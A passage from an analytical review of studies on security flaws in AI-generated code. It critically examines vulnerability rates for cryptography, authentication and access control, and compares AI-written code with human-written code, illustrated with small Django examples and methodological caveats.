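The highest recent rate comes from *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a report for the security consultancy IOActive. Flood gave 730 prompts, none of which mentioned security, to 27 models and coding tools and checked the code with automatic detectors. Of the 756 cryptography results, 70.2% were fully vulnerable, compared with 31.6% of all 19,710 results.

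The rate for cryptography was about the same as for code injection (70.4%) and higher than for attacks through XML files (60.9%), which contradicts the idea that models handle cryptography better than untrusted input. Cross-site scripting and the general category for SQL injection aren't on the report's list of the 25 highest rates, the lowest of which was 46.9%. But SQL injection in the PostgreSQL database has its own entry on the list, with a rate of 70.4% based on a single prompt.

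However, the figure for cryptography rests on only 28 prompts, each given to all 27 systems. Every result in C++, C#, Go, Java, PHP and Rust was flagged as vulnerable, compared with about 54% in the other languages, but those six languages had only ten of the prompts between them, and Rust had one. The systems ranged from a small free model to a coding agent with special security instructions. When all of them fail the same test, the prompt may lead them to the same mistake, or the detector may be flagging safe code.

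The report also contradicts itself. It gives the vulnerability rate for Python as 33.7%, 43.4% and 60.5% on different pages, and says that nine languages failed every cryptography test, although its table shows six. Flood writes that IOActive has published the prompts, code and detectors, so other researchers could check the results. Until someone does, the 70.2% figure is weak evidence of how often models get cryptography wrong.

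When Flood ran the same prompts five times at a setting that makes models' answers more varied, 13.8% of the individual tests got a perfect score in one run and zero in another. This matters for anyone measuring vulnerability rates, because a model that encrypts data safely once may not do so the next time.

### Why one correct choice is easier than five

The lower rates come from tests that usually depend on a single choice. Veracode checks for a weak algorithm, and Blain and Noiseux, who flagged 25% of cryptography programs, looked for weak algorithms and predictable random numbers. A model can often pass by naming a secure algorithm or random number generator, without tracing where the data came from. Its training data also contains many warnings that MD5 and ECB are unsafe.

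Scanners look for the same names, so a program that avoids them all passes even if its cryptography is unsound in some other way, such as storing passwords with SHA-256. This makes the low rates less reassuring. Blain and Noiseux flagged 44% of programs in their authentication category, which covers fast password hashes. The rate may be higher there because the unsafe function is often one that security guides recommend for other purposes.

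The chance of a mistake also grows when a task involves several choices. A hypothetical model that gets each of five independent choices right 90% of the time would get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so 41% of its programs would be flawed. In the same way, a model can usually choose a good algorithm and still do badly at deriving keys from passwords, which requires several choices.

### Errors that the tests rarely cover

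A program can also make all the right choices and then use one of them twice. AES in GCM mode, a widely used form of encryption, needs a fresh number called a nonce for every message. The program uses the key and the nonce to produce a stream of bits, K, and combines it with the message P to make the ciphertext C. The operation, written ⊕, flips each bit of the message where the stream has a 1. If two messages use the same key and nonce, they also use the same stream:

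C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The stream cancels out, so an attacker who knows the first message, perhaps because it was his own order, can calculate the second without the key. Reusing a nonce in GCM also lets an attacker forge messages that the program accepts as genuine.

Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, looked for this mistake in 240 programs by three models. Only 56 compiled. CodeQL raised two alerts, both false. The researchers' own scanner found one program that reused a nonce and another that hard-coded the key "an example very very secret key." The first program generated its nonce with a secure generator but then passed it to two encryption calls, each of which looked correct by itself. Its prompt had asked the model to explain first how to generate nonces safely.

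Two serious flaws in 56 programs is a rate of 3.6%, but this may be a poor guide to larger systems. A short demonstration that encrypts only one message can't reuse a nonce, so it doesn't test whether the model's code would avoid reuse. Elsayed and colleagues also report that 57% of the programs would crash if encryption or decryption failed. An attacker might use such a crash to take a service offline, but it doesn't reveal any data.

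Most of these tests don't check whether a program detects changes to its encrypted data. In CBC mode, an alternative to ECB, an attacker who flips a bit in one encrypted block scrambles that block when it is decrypted, but also flips the same bit in the next. If he knows where a record stores an amount of money, he may be able to change it without reading the rest. GCM detects such changes, while CBC needs a separate check. *Many Repairs, One Direction* counts replacing ECB with CBC as a repair, which is reasonable for studying that one choice, but the repaired program could still accept altered data.

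The perfect scores for public-key encryption have a similar gap. None of the 13 types of misuse that Lu and colleagues checked for concerns padding, the way a program fills out a message before encrypting it with RSA. A program could pass while using an older padding scheme that has led to real attacks.

Key management is harder still to test. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, the safe alternative to putting a password in the code is reading it from the program's environment, meaning settings supplied by the system it runs on. That keeps the password out of the repository, but the program might still write it to a log, or the company might use it for every customer and never change it. The six agents that published syft's signing password in its reports made this kind of mistake, since the password came from the settings rather than the code. To test for such errors, researchers would have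 to run the finished system, look for its secrets in all its output, and check whether an administrator can replace a key without losing access to the old data.

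## Authentication and access control

A flaw in authentication or access control is more often something missing than a wrong choice. For example, a page may not require a login, one function out of many may not check who owns a record, or a rule may allow everything it doesn't forbid. The program still works normally for honest users, so ordinary use and tests rarely reveal the gap. Flaws in cryptography are usually wrong choices that a reviewer can find in the code, such as an old algorithm or a fixed key.

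### What a missing check looks like

This function shows a customer an invoice. It uses Django, a framework that supplies ready-made parts for websites written in Python.

```python
@login_required
def show_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    invoice = get_object_or_404(Invoice, id=invoice_id)
    return render(request, "invoice.html", {"invoice": invoice})
```

The first line sends visitors who haven't logged in to the login page. The third looks up the invoice by the number in the web address, and the last turns it into a page. Any customer with an account can change the number and read someone else's invoice. A version with an ownership test changes only the third line:

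```python
    invoice = get_object_or_404(Invoice, id=invoice_id, customer=request.user)
```

Now the program searches only the invoices that belong to the person making the request. Anyone who tries another customer's number gets the same "not found" page as for a number that doesn't exist.

A developer who tests the first version by opening one of his own invoices sees the right result, and he won't notice the flaw unless he also tries it from another account. A missing login check is just as easy to overlook. If he deleted `@login_required` from the first version, the page would still work for him, but anyone on the internet could also open it without logging in.

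The second version can also be wrong, because the shop's accountant may need to see every invoice, and several buyers at one company may share an account's records.

Defaults determine what happens when a developer forgets a check. If a website makes every page public unless the developer adds a line like `@login_required`, forgetting the line on a new page leaves that page public without causing a visible error. If every page requires a login unless the developer marks it as public, forgetting to mark a page locks out legitimate visitors, and someone soon complains. Permission rules can have unsafe defaults too. For example, if a shop's function for viewing invoices refuses guests but allows every other type of user, couriers can read all the invoices as soon as the shop creates accounts for them.

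An agent can also write the code that supports a security check but omit the check. In one SusVibes task, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to restore the part of aiohttp-session, a Python library, that loads a visitor's session. A session is the record that keeps someone logged in between requests, and the browser identifies it by sending a small piece of data, called a cookie, with each request. SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro stored the session's maximum age and read its creation time, but never compared the two. A thief could still use the account with a cookie copied months earlier, however short an expiry time the site had set. The secure version calculates the session's age and discards the session's contents if that age exceeds the maximum.

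Other flaws in login code come from mishandled input. In a second task, an agent rebuilt the code that redirects users after they log in or out of buildbot, a tool for building and testing software. The agent's code copied the destination address into the server's response without removing line breaks. An attacker could put a line break in a link to set a cookie of his choice in a victim's browser. If another application on the same domain accepted that cookie as a session identifier and the victim then logged in there, the attacker could use the victim's account. SusVibes classifies this weakness as injection, although the harm is unauthorized access to an account.

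### Django's password check

Zhao and colleagues' main example is less obvious because the missing step doesn't affect who can log in. They removed `verify_password()`, which compares a typed password with the stored hash, from Django's code and asked an agent to reimplement it. As in every SusVibes task, the request didn't mention security, but the agent also received a general security reminder.

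SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a working function that returned immediately if the account had an "unusable" password. In Django's *hashers.py*, which contains the real function, an unusable password is an exclamation mark followed by 40 random characters, which can never match anything a user types. A site might store one for employees who log in through their company's account instead of with a password.

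Returning immediately seems sensible because the password can't possibly be right. Django's own developers had written the same thing, as the lines removed in Django's *[5.1.x] Fixed CVE-2024-39329* show:

```python
if password is None or not is_password_usable(encoded):
    return False, False
```

The trouble is that checking an ordinary password is slow by design. Django's default method in version 5.2.5 repeats its calculation a million times. If someone enters a username that doesn't exist, Django calculates a hash anyway and throws it away, so that the response takes about as long as it would for a real user. The early return skips this work. Suppose a hash takes 300 milliseconds and the rest of the request takes 20:

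| Username entered with a wrong password | Work before refusal | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has this name | One discarded hash | 320 ms |
| Account with an ordinary password | One real hash | 320 ms |
| Account with an unusable password, early return | No hash | 20 ms |
| Account with an unusable password, after the fix | One discarded hash | 320 ms |

An attacker can try each name on a list and time the responses. Because network delays vary, he may need to try each name several times and compare the averages. A fast refusal shows that the account exists. After a slow one, he still can't tell whether the name belongs to nobody or to someone with an ordinary password.

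Zhao and colleagues say the flaw reveals whether a user exists, and warn that it could help with spam, phishing and credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other sites. In its security notice, Django reports that the flaw affects only users with unusable passwords and rates its severity as "low". Credential stuffing wouldn't work on these accounts through the password login, since no password opens them. An attacker could still use the names for phishing, and the existence of an account may be private, for example on a site about a medical condition.

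SusVibes counts this solution as vulnerable, just as it would count one that let anybody log in as an administrator. Its vulnerability rate therefore measures how often agents repeat known flaws, but not how much harm those flaws would do.

The agent may have reproduced Django's old code from memory, as models often did in LSCBench. Or it may have written the early return independently, since that is the natural way to write the function. The repaired function hashes a random string before refusing, only to take up time. A developer who didn't know about timing attacks might well delete that line as wasteful.

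Human experts have also found this defence hard to apply everywhere. More than a decade ago, Django's core developers concluded that they could reduce the difference in timing but not eliminate it. In 2026, Django fixed another low-severity flaw of this kind, in a separate function that checks passwords for sites running on the Apache web server. A contributor has since planned to move the defence into shared functions, so that developers don't have to remember it for each way of logging in.

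### Twenty-eight complete applications

Agents do badly at access control in tests built from known vulnerabilities. In LSCBench, for example, about 80% of their working solutions to access control tasks were vulnerable. But such tests include only features that someone once got wrong. To find out which flaws agents introduce when they build complete applications, researchers have to check those applications for every type of flaw.

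Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, published in July 2026, describes one such search. The security company Theori sells Xint, an automated tool for finding flaws, and the report recommends it to readers. Theori used it to scan 28 applications. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 27 small ones. Some were link shorteners written from a careful specification, and the rest were message boards requested with little more than "make me a simple board". The 28th was Gnuboard7, a large content management system that AI had rewritten to make it more secure.

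The scans produced 8,827 raw detections. Merging duplicates reduced these to 513 distinct findings, and further checks left 434, with 196 in the small applications and 238 in Gnuboard7. It is unclear how well the company confirmed them. In describing its method, it says that proofs of concept showed all 434 to be exploitable, but in its caveats it calls them "not exploit-proven" and says they are based on reading the code, without live attacks. It also says in the caveats that about 4% of findings were dropped, whereas the published counts imply 25% for the small applications and 6% for Gnuboard7. The 434 findings are therefore stronger evidence of vulnerabilities than raw scanner alerts, but weaker evidence than successful attacks.

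The table shows the main categories. The chart doesn't label every part, so the figures for injection and for credentials and secrets are calculated from the published totals.

| Type of flaw | Small applications | Gnuboard7 |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) |
| Access control | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |
| Path traversal, request forgery and related flaws | 10 (5%) | 44 (18%) |
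| Exposure of sensitive data | 25 (13%) | 18 (8%) |
| Injection, including cross-site scripting | 3 (2%) | 41 (17%) |
| Weak credentials and secrets | 18 (9%) | 0 (0%) |
| Authentication | 12 (6%) | 4 (2%) |

Resource exhaustion means a user can make the server do too much work, for example by requesting every record at once. It is also usually caused by a missing check. The category includes missing limits on how often someone can send a request, so it may contain login pages that allow unlimited password guesses, which OWASP would count as authentication failures.

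The company had expected many injection and access-control flaws. It concluded that injection "barely showed up" because recent models use parameterised queries and sanitise input without being told to. Injection was rare in the small applications, with three findings in 27 programs, but it accounted for about one in six findings in Gnuboard7. The models also usually added ownership checks in simple cases, such as stopping one user from editing another's post.

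Access control problems caused only two of the 23 flaws that the scanner rated critical in the small applications. Exposed secrets caused 11 (48%), and another six came from debugging features left on or unsafe dependencies. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reported that secrets caused close to half of the critical findings, but did not mention that the figure excludes Gnuboard7.

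Some of these secrets were default values, which can defeat a login system even if every page checks who is logged in. A typical example would be:

```python
SECRET_KEY = os.environ.get("SECRET_KEY", "change-me")
```

This line reads the key for signing session cookies from the server's settings, but uses "change-me" if the administrator hasn't set one. In that case, anyone who guesses the default or has seen the code can sign a cookie that identifies them as the administrator. Without the default, the program could refuse to start until someone supplied a key. The company suspects that models copy such lines from the quick-start examples common in their training data, and that nobody notices because the application still runs.

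### Does access control get worse as software grows?

Access control made up 11% of the findings in the small applications and 28% in Gnuboard7. Xint attributes the difference to the complicated rules that a large application spreads over hundreds of endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts requests, whereas a simple ownership test needs only local information. In one of its examples, a user who manages one message board can also edit a board he doesn't manage, because the program checks that he is a manager but not that he manages the board he is editing.

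Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that models now avoid many well-documented flaws that are visible and fixable in a single line of code, but still struggle with flaws that require an understanding of the whole system.

Size would also increase the number of flaws even if agents were equally reliable in small and large applications. If an agent included the correct check 99% of the time, an application with eight endpoints would have an 8% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of at least one gap, which is all an attacker needs. With 300 endpoints, the chance would be 95%, and the average number of gaps would be three.

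However, the 11% and 28% are shares of flaws, not vulnerability rates. Access control has a smaller share in the small applications partly because they had so many resource-exhaustion flaws. Without those flaws, the shares would be 18% and 31%, which is a smaller rise.

Calculating a vulnerability rate requires the number of endpoints that needed an access-control check, which the company doesn't give. If the small applications had 220 such endpoints in total and Gnuboard7 had 660, both would have ten access-control flaws per 100 endpoints, and the agents would be no worse at access control in the large system.

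Gnuboard7 also differs from the small applications in more than size. It has different features, and AI reworked existing software instead of starting from nothing. *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* (Leano, 2026) describes it as an application that humans built and AI then hardened, while the full report describes a rewrite of an older version. Some of its flaws may therefore come from the original developers. Exploiting others requires administrative access or the ability to install an extension. With only one large system in the comparison, nobody can tell which of these differences caused the rise. The company calls the comparison a contrast, not a rate for large applications in general.

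SusVibes provides a partial check because its tasks vary in how many files the reference solution changes. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced functional and secure solutions for 15.4% of tasks involving one file, 4.3% of those involving two and 3.0% of those involving more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that changes across several files make security harder, but most of the drop occurs because fewer solutions work at all. Among working solutions by all four models in SWE-agent, about 72% were vulnerable on single-file tasks and 78% on the others, calculated from the published percentages. The 78% is based on only 45 solutions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. These tasks also cover all types of flaws, and the number of files changed is not the same as the size of the project.

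A better experiment would have the same agents build several applications, each in a small and a large version, and count the missing checks per endpoint that needed one. Both versions would need the same kinds of permission rules. Otherwise, the large versions might be harder only because their rules are more complicated.

### One expense application, built 1,760 times

Secure Code Warrior, which sells secure-coding training and software for managing the use of AI coding tools, ran a much larger study of a single small application. According to its *AI Trust Index*, 16 models each built the same expense-management program ten times in each of 11 frameworks, producing 1,760 codebases. The program had to handle logins, file uploads, payments and a database. RMIT University in Australia helped develop the method and took part in the study of the first six models. The company later added the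 other ten by itself.

The company scanned every codebase with Semgrep and Bearer, and the Python ones with Bandit too, then used an AI agent to remove false alarms. In its press release, Secure Code Warrior (2026) gives an average of 15 confirmed vulnerabilities per codebase, 4.3 of them severe. The three most common types accounted for almost half of the more than 27,000 vulnerabilities:

| Weakness | Confirmed findings | Average per codebase |
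|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information in log files (CWE-532) | 8,543 | 4.9 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 2,949 | 1.7 |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 1,348 | 0.8 |

A password or login token in a log lets anyone who can read the log use the account it belongs to, so the most common weakness can also undermine authentication. One repeated mistake can trigger many alerts, so the high count doesn't necessarily mean that models make many different mistakes.

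Hard-coded credentials are prominent in both companies' results, but the results differ on cross-site scripting. Xint found almost no injection of any kind in its small applications, while Secure Code Warrior found an average of more than one case of cross-site scripting per codebase. The two companies tested different applications, frameworks and models, and used different methods to detect and count flaws. Their similar overall averages of about 15 findings per application are a coincidence, because more than half of Xint's 434 findings came from Gnuboard7 and its small applications averaged seven.

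The larger study provides less evidence on access control than its size suggests. The press release lists broken access control among the most common groups of weaknesses but gives no count. An expense program needs ownership checks, for example to stop employees from reading each other's claims. Yet Semgrep found none of the access-control flaws in Duarte and colleagues' test, and the AI agent could only reject the scanners' alerts, not add flaws they had missed. The flaws counted as broken access control are therefore probably those with a recognisable pattern, such as path traversal.

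Secure Code Warrior has since replaced these results with a new version, the *AI Trust Index* (2026), and considers the two not comparable. In the July study, agents run by one fixed model planned and supervised the work of every model tested, so some of the flaws may reflect the supervising model's instructions. The company also didn't record whether the programs worked, so a model could look safer by leaving out features. In the new version, each model works alone as a coding agent, and the company checks the finished program against the specification.

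Some models in the new version also received secure-coding rules. With these rules, operating-system command injection fell by 50–79%, but logging of sensitive information fell by only 10–30%. Sensitive logging is probably harder to prevent because the model has to identify which values in each program are private.

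## AI-written and human-written code compared

Few of the tests described so far show whether AI writes less secure code than people do. Most have no human baseline. In SusVibes and LSCBench, every task is a feature that a human programmer once implemented with a vulnerability, so the human vulnerability rate on those tasks is 100% by design. A fair comparison needs code that people and AI wrote for similar purposes, checked with the same detector.

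Two approximate comparisons of AI-written and human-written code gave conflicting results. When models rewrote functions from open-source projects, their versions usually had more flaws than the originals. But changes that coding agents contributed to real projects contained suspicious patterns less often than changes by people.

### The same functions, written by people and by models

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares 507,044 Python and Java functions from almost 17,000 GitHub projects with versions written by three models: GPT-3.5 Turbo (a ChatGPT model from April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The models worked from each function's docstring, a short description of what it does. The researchers ran Semgrep's security rules on all four versions of every function.

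The same three researchers, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, extended this work in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026). They kept the Python and Java results and added 280,518 functions in C, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B in place of ChatGPT. The newer paper therefore doesn't independently confirm the Python and Java results. The table shows the share of functions in which Semgrep found at least one weakness.

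| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The human-written code had the lowest vulnerability rate in Python and Java, although Qwen almost matched it in Python. In C the rates were similar, except that Qwen's appeared to be lower than the human rate. Part of that advantage is spurious, because Semgrep couldn't find weaknesses in the 16% of Qwen's C answers that were empty or malformed.

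The models' functions were also about half as long as the human ones. In C, Semgrep reported more weaknesses in the human code (58,061) than in any model's, but the human code had far more lines. Dividing the findings by the average function length gives about 8 weaknesses per 1,000 lines for the human code and 11 to 25 for the models' code. The human code had fewer reported weaknesses per line in all three languages.

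Which measure is fairer depends on why the models wrote less. Improta and colleagues think that the models left out error handling, unusual cases and checks on parameters. If so, the rate per function makes the models look too good, because a developer would have to add the missing code, which could introduce more flaws. If the models did the same job more concisely, the rate per function is the better measure. The researchers didn't run any of the functions, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

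### Which weaknesses the models added

Since people and models wrote the same functions, their counts for each type of weakness can be compared directly. These are some of the most common types:

| Weakness | Language | Human | ChatGPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | Python | 2,243 | 13,419 | 10,908 | 7,318 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Python | 1,152 | 1,294 | 1,305 | 1,179 |
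| Weak cryptographic algorithm (CWE-327) | Python | 1,097 | 1,626 | 1,668 | 1,148 |
| Predictable random numbers (CWE-330) | Python | 1,272 | 2,045 | 1,853 | 1,889 |
| Unchecked error conditions (CWE-754) | Python | 13,157 | 1,539 | 528 | 8,214 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Java | 14 | 2,886 | 3,738 | 4 |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | Java | 784 | 1,737 | 5,199 | 901 |
| Sensitive information in logs (CWE-532) | Java | 3,736 | 6,915 | 30,031 | 9,271 |

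The models' Python code had three to six times as many command injection findings as the human code. Cotroneo and colleagues don't explain this, but their task setup may be part of the reason. If a function should compress a folder, its original author could call a helper from elsewhere in the project, while a model that sees only the description has to implement the compression itself, perhaps by running an operating system command. A coding agent that can search the project might find the helper, so the difference could be smaller in practice.

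SQL injection was only slightly more common in the models' Python code than in the human-written code, which fits Veracode's finding that models usually avoid it. Weak cryptography was up to 1.5 times as common. The path traversal counts are harder to interpret because Qwen's code triggered the Semgrep rule four times and DeepSeek's 3,738 times on the same tasks. The difference probably comes from a particular way of opening files that the rule recognises.

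Unchecked error conditions made up half of all findings in human Python code, and Semgrep gave nearly all of them its lowest severity rating. Excluding them, the models' code had two to three times as many findings as human code, instead of 1.3 to 1.6 times. The difference in Java also depends on severity. ChatGPT's Java code had about 7 times as many high-severity findings as human code, DeepSeek's about 11 times, and Qwen's 1.6 times.

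In C, the models' code had 23–51% fewer findings than the human code for the classic buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it reserved. Much of this may be because the models wrote shorter functions, which contain less code that could overflow. But the models' code had more race conditions, in which something changes after a program checks it and before the program uses it. Semgrep found 3,089 of these in the human code and between 3,739 and 6,593 in each model's.

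Missing login and permission checks are not among the most common weaknesses in any of the three languages, but Semgrep rarely detects them. This comparison therefore provides evidence about input handling, cryptography and secrets, but almost none about authentication and access control.

It also compares the models' uncorrected first drafts with human code from public projects, which other developers may have reviewed and corrected over several years. The models are also old. Improta and colleagues tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, and about a third of its answers had a security finding. But they had picked the tasks from the most error-prone in their collection, so that figure can't be compared with the 5.6% for human Python code.

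### Pull requests from agents and people

Kraishan compared code that agents and people submitted to real projects between December 2024 and July 2025. The data cover 37,623 pull requests, 33,596 of them from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The security comparison uses only 8,933 pull requests that added Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code.

Kraishan searched the added lines for text patterns that suggest any of eight weaknesses, including hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and weak cryptography. A match is called a security smell, meaning a sign of a possible but unconfirmed flaw.

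| Pattern | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Running text as code (CWE-95) | 0.2% | 0.8% |

For the other six weaknesses, the difference between agents' code and people's code was not statistically significant. Weak cryptography and cross-site scripting were slightly more common in the agents' code, but there were so few cases that the difference could easily be due to chance.

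The result for credentials is the opposite of the one for Java functions. A model writing an isolated function may insert a made-up password to complete the code, while an agent can look up where the project already stores its passwords. The agents also used newer models, and maintainers could reject or correct their code. Any of these differences could explain the lower rate.

The 2.9% rate mostly reflects Codex, which wrote 59% of the agents' pull requests in the security comparison. The rate was 2.5% for Codex, 1.6% for Cursor and 9.5% for Claude Code, whose pull requests were much longer.

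The selection of pull requests may also have made Claude Code look worse. The published totals suggest that, among the pull requests whose code Kraishan obtained, maintainers had merged nearly all of those from people, Codex, Devin and Cursor, but had not merged about 41% of Claude Code's. Some of Claude Code's smells may therefore be in changes that maintainers turned down. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because a similar share of Copilot's pull requests were unmerged, and Copilot had slightly fewer smells per line than people did.

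Several other features of the study make the overall comparison less certain:

- The human pull requests all came from 810 projects to which agents also contributed. About 71% of the agents' pull requests in the full data set came from other projects, and the security comparison apparently includes them, so part of the gap may reflect differences between projects.
- People's pull requests may contain AI-written code as well, since a developer who uses an assistant normally submits the result under his own name.
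- Developers decided which tasks to give to agents. As Kraishan points out, they may have chosen small, clearly specified ones.
- All the projects had more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Agents may be used differently in private code or in small projects.

Text patterns are also easy to get wrong. An early version of the path traversal pattern matched ordinary lines that import other files, which inflated the count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. None of the eight patterns detects a missing login or permission check. The study is good evidence that agents in early 2025 weren't adding many hard-coded passwords to popular projects, but it can't show whether their access control was better or worse than people's.

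### Files that credit an AI tool

Another way to find AI-written code is to search for files in which developers say they used AI. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". After removing duplicates, text files and files in unsuitable programming languages, they had 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. They then excluded 586 in which the search term wasn't in a comment. CodeQL reported at least one CWE in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files (12.1%).

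That rate is four times the one for agents' pull requests, but the two figures measure different things. A whole file usually contains more code than the lines added by one change, and Schreiber and Tippe used a set of CodeQL rules that covers code quality as well as security. Many of the CWEs they found do little or no harm. In Copilot's Python files, 136 of the 238 findings were variables that the program set but never used. The five most common findings in ChatGPT's Python files were unused variables, dead code, two kinds of careless error handling, and files or other resources left open.

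Among the more serious findings, CodeQL reported 81 cases of CWE-307, the weakness that allows unlimited password guesses, in ChatGPT's JavaScript files. Few other authentication flaws have been counted in real AI-written code. A scanner can detect CWE-307 because the defence, a limit on repeated requests, usually takes a standard form.

Schreiber and Tippe had no human-written files for comparison, so their 12.1% rate doesn't show that AI made the code worse. AI also may not have written all of the flawed lines. The researchers treated everything below a comment crediting an AI tool as AI-written, and in half of the affected files the nearest such comment was at least 43 lines above the first security-related finding. A comment about using ChatGPT could also belong to a program that sends questions to ChatGPT, although they checked samples to reduce such errors. People who credit an AI tool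 may be students or beginners more often than professional developers, which would also affect the rate.

### Where projects use AI code

A low overall vulnerability rate would be unsurprising if developers use AI mainly for documentation and tests. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Peking University and Tencent tried to measure this without relying on developers to label their code. They built a detector that predicts whether a person or a model wrote a file. They ran it on changes made from 2022 to mid-2025 to GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects, and on more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities.

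They conclude that AI writes mostly tests, documentation and other routine code, while people still write most of the core logic and security-critical configuration. Their own figures only partly support this:

| Kind of file | Share labelled as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 38.6% |
| Core logic | 34.5% |
| Tests | 22.3% |
| Configuration and data | 9.7% |

The detector labelled a larger share of core logic than of tests as AI-written, which contradicts the paper's summary. According to these figures, people wrote most of the core logic, but also most of the tests and documentation. The configuration category includes all configuration and data files, so there is no separate figure for security-critical settings.

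The detector is also too inaccurate for such comparisons. Wang and colleagues combined five existing detectors of AI-written text and tested the combination on about 80,000 files, half written by people and half by models. It recognised 72.2% of the AI-written files and was right about 71.6% of the files it labelled as AI-written, so it must have mislabelled about 29% of the human-written files.

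This error matters much more when AI wrote a minority of the files. If AI wrote 1,000 of a project's 10,000 files, the detector would correctly label 722 of them as AI-written, but it would also give that label to about 2,580 of the 9,000 human-written files. The estimated AI share would be 33% instead of the true 10%, and 78% of the files labeled as AI-written would be human work.

The real error rate could be higher still. The researchers used human code from 2008 to 2010, before modern language models, to be sure that people had written it. The AI code came from 11 recent models that wrote programs for 165 set tasks. The two halves of the test differ in age and purpose as well as authorship, so a detector could do well partly by recognising modern code, and might then mistake recent human code for AI-written code.

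Two results suggest that the detector mistook some human-written code for AI-written code. TypeScript had the highest share of supposedly AI-written files, at 45%. But the language only appeared in 2012, so the test had no human-written TypeScript from the chosen period. The detector also put AI's contribution at 60–68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT was not released until late that year.

Errors in the other direction are likely too. The shares for tests and configuration are both below the 29% that the detector should report if people had written every file, so its error rate must vary by file type. The differences in the table may therefore reflect the detector's errors more than developers' behavior. The researchers also removed documentation and configuration files from the human half of the test, so nobody knows how well the detector works on them.

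### What the detector attributes to AI

Wang and colleagues used the same detector to determine whether people or AI had introduced known vulnerabilities. They attributed more than 75% to people. Of those they attributed to AI, 62.7% involved input validation and encoding, 20.6% code quality and risky functions, and 9.6% access control and permissions. It is unclear whether these percentages cover all the vulnerabilities attributed to AI or only the types with the highest AI share.

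In either case, the 9.6% is a share of flaws, not a vulnerability rate, and the paper doesn't report how much access-control code AI wrote. It also gives no matching percentage for human-written code, so readers can't tell whether 9.6% is unusually low. Because of the detector's errors, many of the flaws attributed to AI probably came from people.

The weakness names also need checking, because those given for the two types with the highest AI shares, CWE-1236 (50.7%) and CWE-916 (43.1%), do not match MITRE's list. Wang and colleagues call CWE-1236 "Use of Incorrectly Escaped Output", but MITRE defines it more narrowly, as exporting text to a spreadsheet file where it can run as a formula. They describe CWE-916 as the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm, which is MITRE's name for CWE-327. CWE-916 is the use of a password hash that is too quick to compute.

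If the numbers are right and the names are wrong, the result for CWE-916 fits the laboratory evidence that models often choose a fast hash for passwords. But the paper gives no case counts for either type, and a high percentage of a rare weakness may mean only a few vulnerabilities.

Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in severity between the flaws they attributed to AI and those they attributed to people, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. This is weak evidence that the two are equally serious, because a detector that puts many flaws in the wrong group makes the groups look more alike than they are. Of the flaws attributed to AI, 86.8% could be exploited over a network, compared with 80.8% of those attributed to people, but that may be because developers use AI more for web applications.

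### Pull requests about security

Agents' pull requests show more reliably where AI code is used, because each one records which agent submitted it. For *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and descriptions of the same 33,596 agent pull requests that Kraishan used, then checked the matches by hand. They found that 1,293 of the 33,596, or about 4%, concerned security.

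A minority of these fixed a particular vulnerability. More often, the agents did supporting work such as adding tests, writing documentation, changing configuration and improving error handling. The 4% is not the share of the agents' changes that could create a security flaw, because a change can create one without mentioning security. For example, a pull request that adds a search page may never mention it, but a mistake in the page's database query could expose every customer's data.

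Maintainers merged the security-related pull requests less often than agents' other pull requests and took longer to review them. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny, which is plausible, but a slow review can also mean that the change waited in a queue or that few people were qualified to judge it. Rejection was more strongly associated with complex changes and wordy descriptions than with explicit security topics. Maintainers may therefore be rejecting changes because they are hard to understand rather than because they are insecure.

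Documentation also makes up a large part of what developers produce with AI. In Schreiber and Tippe's search, 39% of the files that mentioned an AI tool were in documentation formats, and the researchers removed them. These files can't contain an SQL injection flaw, so including them in a vulnerability rate would make AI look much safer.

### Why field rates are lower than laboratory rates

In laboratory tests built from known vulnerabilities, agents usually left a flaw in more than half of their working solutions. In real projects, fewer than 3% of their pull requests contained a suspicious pattern. Both figures could be right because they measure different things.

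Suppose developers give an agent 1,000 tasks, of which 100 involve code where a serious mistake is possible, such as a login or a database query. The agent makes such a mistake in 50 of those 100. Reviewers then reject 20 of the 50 flawed changes, along with 200 of the 950 sound ones. A researcher later searches the merged code for text patterns and finds half of the remaining flaws.

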